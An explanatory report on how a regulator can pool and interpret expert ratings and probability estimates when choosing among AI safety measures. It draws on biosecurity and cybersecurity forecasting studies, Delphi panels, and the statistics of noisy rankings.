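The justification is that evaluators may each have different evidence. Suppose three evaluators start from a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then learns a separate fact that triples the odds, so each arrives at 3 to 9, or 25%. Any ordinary average of their estimates is also 25%, but someone who knew all three facts would triple the odds three times and reach 27 to 9, or 75%.

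If all three evaluators had read about the same fact, the right pooled estimate would be 25%, and an estimate of 75% would result from counting that fact three times. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when the evaluators' information is shared, and multiplying their probabilities when it is private. When all the evaluators give the same forecast, multiplying can produce a different one, so this method gives up a property that seems hard to question. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) likewise distinguishes how a pool responds to evidence that everyone has from how it responds to evidence that only one person has.

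This example also exposes a danger in the usual method. Squaring the pooled odds of 1 to 3 gives 1 to 9, which takes the forecast back to 10% when the evidence points to 75%. The method assumes that the evaluators started from 50%, whereas for a rare harm they usually start much lower. The analyst should therefore extremise away from the starting point:

pooled odds = starting odds × (geometric mean of odds ÷ starting odds)^a

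The exponent a is 1 if the evaluators share all their evidence and equals the number of evaluators if their evidence is completely separate. Here, the second case gives odds of (1 ÷ 9) × 3³ = 3, or a probability of 75%.

Tests on events with known outcomes favour the geometric mean of odds over the average probability, but give mixed support for extremising. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 forecasters had answered. The geometric mean of odds beat the average probability, and extremising improved it further. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds again beat the average. Extremising it by raising the odds to the power of 2.5 made little difference on one measure of accuracy and did worse on another that penalises confident errors more heavily.

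*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes a more principled alternative, which is to treat each expert's forecast as evidence and update on it. This requires a model of what each expert knows and how their knowledge overlaps, and the calculation is intractable in the general case.

A regulator should be reluctant to extremise forecasts about AI measures, because the evaluators will often have read the same reports and there are few resolved questions from which to estimate the right power. Extremising can also change estimates of small risks greatly. Squaring the pooled odds in the example with X and Y would cut the estimated risk without either measure from 3.59% to 0.14%. X's relative reduction would rise from 67% to 90%, but the absolute drop in risk would shrink from 2.4 percentage points to 0.12. X would therefore look more effective but much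 less worth paying for.

### Safeguards against biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the 2025 study whose main forecasts appeared in the first section. The institute calls the study the largest of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons. Its 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The study also included 22 *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

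The participants forecast the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, first without conditions and then for 13 scenarios about what language models could do. To study safeguards, the institute asked them to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and then to forecast the risk with two kinds of measure:

- Companies keep their most capable models closed, so that nobody can download and modify them, and add protection against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's restrictions.
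- Major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

In the 50% scenario, the experts' median forecast was 1.25% without these measures and 0.4% with both, a drop of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. The 1.5% forecast is for other capability scenarios, so using it as the starting point here would overstate the drop as 1.1 points. The result covers both kinds of measure together, so a regulator cannot use it to decide which one to require first.

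The institute used the group's median forecasts, so the 68% reduction may have the problem shown in the table with X and Y. The median forecast without the safeguards may come from one expert and the median with them from another. The median of the experts' individual reductions could be higher or lower than 68%.

The institute's chart of the capability scenarios shows a 95% confidence interval for each median. This interval estimates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it is much narrower than the range of the experts' opinions. With 46 experts, it typically runs from about the 16th-lowest answer to the 31st, so about two-thirds of the answers fall outside it. A regulator who mistook the interval for the spread of opinion would greatly underestimate how much the experts disagree.

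*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect a language model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This is a reason for caution about the participants' forecasts of the risk if such a model existed, since both kinds of forecast depend on understanding what the models can do. It does not show that the risk forecasts were wrong.

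### Estimates that feed risk models

An analyst can estimate the risk of a disaster by estimating the steps that lead to it and combining them, instead of asking for the overall risk directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. It considers AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. If a study of the practical obstacles to an attack also gave worrying results, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic.

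SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used expert panels to model cyberattacks, beginning with one step of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from a language model. They gave the experts a baseline of a 25% chance of success without a model and described the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The average estimates were 30–35% for the models then available and 40–65% for models that could solve nearly all of Cybench. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two experts' answers after confirming that those two had misread the question.

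A larger SaferAI project covers nine kinds of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the expected damage into four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate these factors for a ransomware attack on small companies. For each factor and each level of AI capability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. They turned these answers into probability distributions. A computer then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the damage. Every expert had the same chance of selection, so the result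 is a linear pool with equal weights.

Multiplying each expert's own estimates before averaging across experts can give a different result from averaging each step first. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step an 80% chance of success while another gives each 20%. Averaging each step first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. Multiplying first gives 64% and 4%, which average 34%. The first method gives a lower figure because it also combines one expert's 80% for one step with the other's 20% for the other step, a pairing that neither expert believes.

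The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The pooled distribution of damage was so skewed that its mean was higher than three quarters of the results. A small share of very high values therefore accounts for much of the expected damage, and a median would not have reflected how high they were.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI panel's, so the choice of panel can matter more than the choice of pooling method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also studies AI panels for risk estimation, cites earlier work in which AI ratings correlated only moderately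 with people's and had a positive bias.

These models estimate how much risk AI adds, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also lists comparing measures among their possible uses. For example, evaluators could estimate how much output filtering would reduce the number of capable attackers, and the model would convert that into damage avoided. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The method treats some related factors as unrelated, even though more attackers would probably try if success became more likely, and it probably underestimates rare but enormous losses.

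### Can people estimate tiny probabilities?

Critics argue that nobody can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, so pooling such estimates only makes guesses look precise. Estimates this small are indeed very hard to check. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each still has about a 5% chance of seeing none of them happen. Few people have made that many forecasts about rare disasters, and most of those forecasts are about the future.

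Some experts on SaferAI's panels appear to have given careless estimates. One expert in the ransomware study gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had ignored the latter. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among its future projects.

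Groups of forecasters also differ in how they judge rare events. Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than specialists. The two groups were closest on natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%. This may be because natural pandemics have a long history, while engineered ones have almost none.

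But people can estimate some of the components. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person and steps in familiar kinds of attack, but it suggests that specialists have real knowledge of such steps. If an attack requires three steps that each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the whole attack has a 0.1% chance, so evaluators can estimate three ordinary probabilities instead of one tiny one. But their errors also multiply. If they estimate 20% for each step, the result is eight times too high.

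Forecasts of intermediate results offer another check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with only a doubling of that risk. The trial can test their predictions about skills but not their estimates of outbreak risk.

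If evaluators give scores from 0 to 10 instead of probabilities, a regulator choosing between X and Y still needs some idea of how much harm each would prevent, and the scores don't show this. Explicit probabilities at least show where the evaluators disagree. To make small probabilities easier to judge, the regulator can ask for "1 in 1,000" instead of 0.1%, and can also ask directly what proportion of the risk a measure would remove.

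The analyst should then test whether the choice depends on differences that evaluators probably can't judge. If evaluator 2 had put the risk with X at 0.5% instead of 0.1%, X's lead under the geometric mean of odds would shrink from 67% vs. 43% to 44% vs. 43%. Under the mean, X would still lead by 48% to 41%, but that result depends on evaluator 1's estimate of 20%. The regulator should ask evaluator 1 to explain that estimate before relying on it.

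## Disagreement, and what rounds of discussion do to it

When evaluators explain their scores, a regulator can begin to see why they disagree, and the right response depends on the reason. Suppose one evaluator gives audits a 2 out of 10 and another gives them an 8. Apart from noise, a gap this large can have four causes:

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the question | One imagines voluntary audits, the other compulsory ones | Clearer wording, then new ratings |
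| Different information | Only one knows that auditors in a trial missed most of the planted faults | Sharing the evidence |
| Different threat models | One worries about outside attackers, the other about companies that hide test results | Separate ratings for each threat |
| Different values | One cares mainly about preventing deaths, the other equally about discrimination | A fair decision about priorities |

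Averaging reduces noise well, but it is a poor remedy for most of these causes of disagreement. If one evaluator took the question to be about voluntary audits and the other about compulsory ones, their average of 5 isn't a rating of either. If only one of them knows about the trial, the average gives half the weight to someone who would probably change their score after reading about it.

Different threat models can produce a large gap between evaluators who agree about the measure itself. Suppose evaluators L and M both give output filtering an 8 against people who ask a chatbot for help with an attack, and a 1 against companies that hide dangerous test results. L thinks that 20% of the danger comes from the attackers, and M thinks that 90% does. Their overall ratings are:

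- L: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4
- M: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3

Separate ratings for each threat would show that L and M disagree only about where the danger comes from, and there may be evidence on that. If the weights expressed priorities, as in the first section's filtering example, no evidence could settle the disagreement, but discussion might at least show the regulator that it is about priorities.

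Saeri and colleagues consider their experts' disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks largely factual, so better data could in principle resolve it, but they consider disagreement about who is responsible largely a matter of values. For example, whether suppliers of computing power and data should answer for harm from interacting AI systems depends on how much blame someone deserves for contributing to harm indirectly.

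### The same average from a united and a divided panel

Four evaluators rate two measures from 1 to 5. All four give measure X a 3, while two give measure Y a 1 and two give it a 5. Both measures have a mean and a median of 3, but no evaluator gave Y a 3.

If the evaluators are estimating a fact, at least two of them are badly wrong about Y, and finding out which two could be worth a lot. Suppose a third measure, Z, would certainly be worth 3.5, and each side is equally likely to be right about Y. Without more evidence, the regulator should choose Z. If a trial could settle the dispute, the regulator would switch to Y half of the time and keep Z otherwise, for an expected value of:

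½ × 5 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.25

The trial is therefore worth up to 0.75 points. A trial of X would be worth nothing if the evaluators are right that X's value is 3, because the regulator would choose Z anyway.

If the panelists rate Y differently because their values differ, a trial can't resolve the disagreement. Requiring Y would please half of the panel and dismay the other half, while requiring X would leave everyone lukewarm. The regulator might then look for a version of Y that removes the opponents' objection, but to do that it has to know what the objection is.

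### Reporting spread, camps and subgroups

The standard deviation separates these two measures, since it is 0 for X and 2 for Y. But it can't always distinguish two camps from general agreement with a few exceptions. In the invented example below, eight evaluators rate two other measures:

| | Number of 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
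| Measure P | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Measure Q | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 3 |

The range of the middle half of the scores, called the *interquartile range*, does show the difference. Publishing the number of evaluators who gave each score is better than publishing any single statistic, and it takes little space for a short list.

A gap in the middle of the scale does not prove that there are two camps. If five evaluators picked scores from 1 to 5 at random, there would be a 33% chance that nobody picked 3. Two camps are more likely if the same people side together on related measures, or if their comments give the same reasons.

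Reporting results by subgroup can help explain a divide, but small groups are misleading. Suppose the two evaluators who gave Y a 1 are engineers and the two who gave it a 5 are lawyers. If profession had no influence, the scores would still split perfectly along professional lines one time in three. With four engineers and four lawyers, that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. An analyst who also splits the panel by employer, country and age will probably find some pattern, so analysts should choose the subgroups before seeing the ratings. They should also report the number of people in each subgroup alongside its average.

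### How a Delphi study works

The best-known way for evaluators to learn from one another is the Delphi study, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. An organiser writes the questions, and evaluators answer them separately, usually with reasons. The organiser then shows everyone how the group answered and the reasons they gave, without names, and the evaluators may revise their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The organiser then combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

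Evaluators don't know who said what, so a famous professor's view should carry no more weight than its reasons deserve. They can also change their minds without embarrassment. According to Saeri and colleagues, the rounds bring out genuine disagreement and reduce artificial disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions or hasty reasoning.

The organiser has a lot of influence. A summary that quotes three arguments for audits and one against them may move the group towards audits. Evaluators who see only the average rating, without the reasons behind it, have little basis for revising their own ratings except the wish to be closer to the group.

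### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a related method that does not try to produce agreement. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each evaluator studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. For a quantity, this usually consists of the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lies in the range.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names. The evaluators compare their evidence and check whether they have understood the question in the same way.
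3. **Estimate.** Each evaluator gives a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second estimates, usually with equal weights, though weights from test questions are also possible.

If one evaluator gives audits a 2 and another gives them an 8, discussion might reveal that one of them had imagined voluntary audits. The facilitator could then specify compulsory audits before the second estimate. A typical Delphi study can also correct the wording, but this takes another round of questionnaires. In a conversation, people can ask what a term means and get an answer immediately. But conversation also gives confident speakers more influence, even if the final estimates are private.

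### Undecided or divided

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, developed in the 1980s, is a way to judge when medical procedures are worth performing. A panel, typically of nine doctors, rates the appropriateness of a procedure from 1 to 9 for many kinds of patient. A procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by a wide enough margin, regardless of cost. The doctors first rate the cases privately, then discuss them in a moderated meeting, and then rate them again.

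The method classifies a procedure as appropriate if the median is from 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is from 1 to 3, but only if there is no disagreement. In a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three ratings are from 1 to 3 and at least three are from 7 to 9. Everything else counts as uncertain. The ratings below are invented:

| Panel | Ratings | Median | Disagreement | Classification |
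|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | No | Uncertain |
| Divided | 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 9 | 5 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Divided, with a high median | 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | Yes | Uncertain |

The word "uncertain" describes all three panels, so a report should also state whether their members disagreed. An undecided panel may need better evidence, or it may have correctly judged that the benefits and harms are about equal. If a panel is divided, someone needs to find out why its members disagree.

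The rule prevents a high median from hiding a substantial minority, but it depends on sharp cut-offs. If the evaluator who gave a 3 in the last row had given a 4, only two low ratings would remain, and the measure would count as appropriate. The limit of three ratings suits a panel of nine, so a regulator with five evaluators would have to choose another limit, preferably before rating begins.

A regulator could also copy the method's use of specific cases. Evaluators asked to rate "third-party audits" may each picture a different kind of audit, which is less likely if they are asked to rate "a two-week audit, with full access to the model, before the release of any system that can write working malware". Detailed cases reduce disagreement about what the question means, but each measure then needs several ratings, one for each case.

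### RAND's study of legal and policy measures

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study that applied the Delphi method to measures much like those on the regulator's short list. Over three online rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give developers a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

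The experts were not very optimistic about any of them, and most categories came out as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest that decision-makers concentrate on what states, companies and non-profits can do without the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for faults.

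The low position of mandatory audits is compatible with the survey by Uuk and colleagues, even though third-party audits were one of its three leading measures. That survey assumed a well-executed legal requirement, which removes the main obstacles to a mandate. Someone could consistently believe that good audits would work, that Congress will not require them and that a badly designed requirement would do harm. Averaging the two results would therefore be a mistake. A regulator that already has the power to require audits can largely ignore doubts about Congress, but it still has to consider whether a mandate is desirable.

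By the end of the study, participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learned from one another's arguments about legal or political obstacles, or pessimistic answers may have made others more pessimistic. Even experts working alone might have lowered their ratings that winter, because a new US administration took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI safety. A comparison group that answered the same questions at the same times without feedback would have separated the effect of the news from the effect of the rounds.

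### Two scenarios for 24 risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered risks rather than measures, but its two scenarios indirectly suggest what measures might achieve. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new mitigations aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

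For each scenario and each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the points at each level, which gives a linear pool with equal weights. *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, explains how to turn such a distribution into one score by multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results. For example, a risk with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points on levels 1 to 5 has an expected severity of 2.55.

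Expected severity was lower with mitigations for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe also fell. The table shows four of the five most severe risks, with reductions calculated from the rounded results:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
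| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the largest drops in percentage points were for risks with a high starting figure. The experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, some measures may already be under way, or a high number may have more room to fall. The study doesn't show which of these explains the pattern. It also doesn't link the drop to any particular measure, because the researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring the experts on a number, such as a share of national income. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. For example, one expert might have answered 12% assuming compulsory audits, and another might have given the same answer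 assuming a few voluntary promises.

Averaging distributions also hides the difference between experts' individual uncertainty and disagreement among them. If half of the experts were certain that a risk would cause negligible harm and the other half were certain of catastrophe, the average would put 50 points on each of those levels, just as it would if every expert thought the two equally likely. Similarly, an average catastrophe risk of 10% could come from ten experts who all say 10%, or from nine who say 2% and one who says 82%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe even though the typical expected severity was close to "substantial", the middle level. Their data are public, so readers can examine the responses behind the averages.

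### What the rounds could and could not clear up

Saeri and colleagues collected the first answers in September 2025. In October and November they showed the experts charts of the group's previous answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, and invited them to revise their own answers. To save effort, the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, so an unchanged rating may reflect either a settled opinion or a wish to finish quickly.

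Three rounds did not remove every misunderstanding. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare and rights of AI systems. The definitions of harm covered only people, institutions and the environment, but the experts' comments showed that some were rating harm to AI systems and others harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Fixing the misunderstanding required changing the question rather than giving the experts more feedback on the group's ratings.

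Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5, and the researchers defined consensus as more than 60% of answers equal to the median and at least 90% within one point of it. When the median for an actor's vulnerability to a risk was 5, the experts reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 requires about half of the answers to be 5s, while a median of 3 requires only that the middle answer be a 3.

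The experts agreed much less when they had to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk.

### Desirable measures that experts do not expect

Some Delphi studies, called *policy Delphis*, collect the main options and arguments on a question that has no single correct answer, rather than aiming for consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in mid-2024 with 29 experts on European AI governance, most of them academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks or non-profits. The experts gave predicted outcomes, such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI, separate scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and desirability.

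The two ratings often diverged. Experts considered some of the most desirable policies, including more participation by citizens, less probable and less feasible. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap. A single question about how "promising" a policy is would have hidden it. For example, a policy that scores 5 for desirability and 2 for probability has the same average, 3.5, as one that scores 3 and 4, although the first may need political support and the second a better design.

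A low probability is also a poor argument against a measure if the reader of the ratings can introduce it. Experts may rate citizen panels as unlikely because they expect the authorities to be uninterested. If the authorities then drop the idea because of that rating, the forecast has helped cause the outcome it predicted. A regulator should instead ask how likely the measure is to work if the regulator tries to introduce it.

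A claim that experts "reached consensus" is hard to interpret without the definition used. Ojanen and colleagues counted a statement as having high consensus if more than 80% of answers were on the same side of the scale, medium consensus above 70% and low consensus above 60%. If 15 of 20 experts give a policy a 5 and the rest give it a 1, that is medium consensus by their rule but no consensus by the rule of Saeri and colleagues, because only 75% of the answers are within a point of the median.

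### Learning or conformity

If ratings move closer together over several rounds, the evaluators may have learned something, or they may have deferred to the group. The final ratings can look the same either way. Suppose five evaluators give audits 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, see that the average is 7, and each move halfway towards it:

| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 1.41 |
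| After feedback | 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8 | 7 | 0.71 |

The spread has halved, but the average is no more accurate than before. The average gets closer to the truth only if evaluators who are further from the truth move more than those who are closer. That can happen when someone who knows about a failed audit trial explains it and keeps their score while the others lower theirs.

Moving towards the group can make an individual's rating more accurate. In the forecasting experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, the experts' average beat 96% of individual forecasts, so most forecasters would have done better by copying it. But copying the average adds no information to the group. An analyst who treats the revised scores in the table as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.35 instead of 0.71 and claim twice the precision for the same average. The spread of the first-round ratings is a safer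 basis for the margin of error.

In the grant-review experiment by Carnes and Pier, each panel settled on its own answer after discussion, which suggests that members conformed to one another. But those discussions were face to face, and anonymous feedback might produce less pressure to conform. We can't yet tell whether the later ratings in the AI studies by Romanosky, Saeri and their colleagues were more accurate than the first ones, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

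Ratings can also converge because evaluators drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose eight evaluators rate a measure 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5. If the two dissenters tire of explaining themselves and leave, the mean rises from 4 to 5 and the standard deviation falls from 1.73 to 0.

Of the 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If 80% of those who finished agreed with a statement, agreement among all 272 could be anywhere from 63% to 84%, depending on what the other 58 thought. In the European study, only 12 of the 22 first-round participants (55%) returned, and seven new people joined. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the answers of new and returning participants, but with groups this small they could easily have missed one. They also changed the questions between rounds and did not show participants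 the full first-round results, so their study did not test convergence.

To tell whether ratings shifted because evaluators changed their minds or because the group's membership changed, an analyst should compare the first and last ratings of the same people, and check whether those who left had given different first-round ratings from those who stayed. A regulator with ten evaluators could also divide them into two groups of five that discuss the measures separately, and check whether both groups reach the same answer. A regulator with only five evaluators can ask anyone who changes a score to write down why. An explanation such as "I hadn't realised the auditors would see only the finished model" is a reason to trust the new score, but if someone changed their score because everyone else had given 6 or above, the regulator has reason to keep using the old one.

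## Picking the best of a few measures from noisy averages

Even if the evaluators share no bias and the regulator has settled on the mean as its rule, the measure with the highest average may not be the best one. Suppose n evaluators independently rate two measures. The true gap between the measures is d points, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of s. Each average then has a noise variance of s² ÷ n, so the gap between the averages has a standard error of s√2 ÷ √n. The better measure gets the higher average with a probability of:

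Φ(d√n ÷ (s√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

If d is 0.3 and s is 1, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, the probability is 68% with 5 evaluators and 83% with 20. Reaching 95% takes about 61 evaluators. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number.

With more than two measures, the result depends on how close the others are to the best one. The table uses the same noise:

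| Rivals of the best measure | 5 evaluators | 20 evaluators | Evaluators needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 0.3 points behind | 68% | 83% | 61 |
| Two, 0.3 and 0.6 points behind | 62% | 82% | 61 |
| Three, all 0.3 points behind | 45% | 66% | 95 |

Adding a weak third measure hardly changes the chance of picking the best one, but adding several close rivals makes a wrong pick more likely. If the evaluators' errors are correlated, n should be the effective number of evaluators. With a correlation of 0.1 between their errors on each measure, that number can't exceed 10, so even a huge panel would pick the better of the two measures in the first row only about 75% of the time.

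### A ranking built on a few ratings each

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. These are research topics rather than safety measures, but the problem of choosing from noisy averages is the same. The researchers invited 515 people, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The list had 105 areas in 20 categories. Experts chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

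- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get its "promise" score. The experts made 546 assessments, or about five per area. The researchers dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, so an area's absence from the ranking is not evidence against it. This removed every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models, including one on auditing mechanisms.

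The table shows four of the top six areas, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
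| Finding and dealing with latent capabilities, which earlier tests missed | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |

The leading area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Three people rated its importance, and all gave it the top score of 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have ranked third, and a 3 would have put it sixth.

Suppose ratings of the same area have a standard deviation of 1. The top-ranked area's score of 21.25 then has a standard error of about 3.5. Its lead over the 15th area is 4.25 points, less than the difference's standard error of about 4.6. The survey therefore can't reliably separate first place from fifteenth. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their results are only directional.

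Their list of the 15 most promising areas consists of those with the highest products. They also describe it as limited to areas that average at least 4 on both questions, but two areas on it average below 4 on tractability: safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" (3.50). Exactly 15 areas in the full table meet the stated condition, and applying it would have replaced those two with communication between AI agents and aligning AI with a plurality of values.

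### Multiplying importance by tractability

The experts rated importance and tractability by stating how strongly they agreed with two sentences. Multiplying the two ratings would give the harm prevented by a $10 million grant if importance were the amount of harm a solution would prevent and tractability were the share of the solution the grant would buy. But the numbers from 1 to 5 are labels for the experts' answers, so the product depends on which numbers the analyst picks. The next table compares numbering the answers from 1 to 5 with numbering them from 0 to 4.

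| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product, 1 to 5 | Product, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 10.00 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 10.13 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 10.06 |

With the original numbering, research into how models reason ties with the second area, tools for explaining what happens inside a model, and scores higher than the third. Numbering the same answers from 0 puts it below both. This change subtracts one from each average, which lowers their product by their sum minus one. If two areas have the same product, the one with more uneven averages has the larger sum, so it loses more. Starting at 0 therefore favours areas that do about equally well on both questions.

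Because the ratings are numbered from 1, an area would score 5 if every expert strongly disagreed that it would reduce severe harm but strongly agreed that money would bring progress. That is higher than the lowest score in the survey, 4.67. If the ratings were numbered from 0, the area would score 0, which seems right for research that prevents no harm.

Multiplying averages can also give a different result from averaging each expert's own product, as with the steps of an attack in the section on pooling. Survey respondents did not always answer both questions, so averaging individual products would have meant discarding some ratings.

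Adding the two averages would avoid the problem of where the numbering starts, but a useless area could then score well by being easy. Reporting the criteria separately avoids choosing a formula. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which presents a 2026 research agenda written with RAND and others, lists the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective separately. Many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out, and a single combined score would hide this. If a regulator needs one number, it is better to ask evaluators directly for the expected reduction in harm from a stated amount of money.

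### The winner's curse

Even if every measure's estimate is unbiased, the highest one is usually too high, because a measure is more likely to come first when its error happens to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decisions based on estimates. The same effect is known as the *winner's curse* in auctions for things of uncertain value, such as oil fields, where the bidder who most overestimates the value tends to win and pay too much.

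Their simplest example has three equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, and with 30 such options it is about 2 standard errors too high. If five evaluators rate four equally good measures and each rating has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest average rating is typically about 0.46 points too high.

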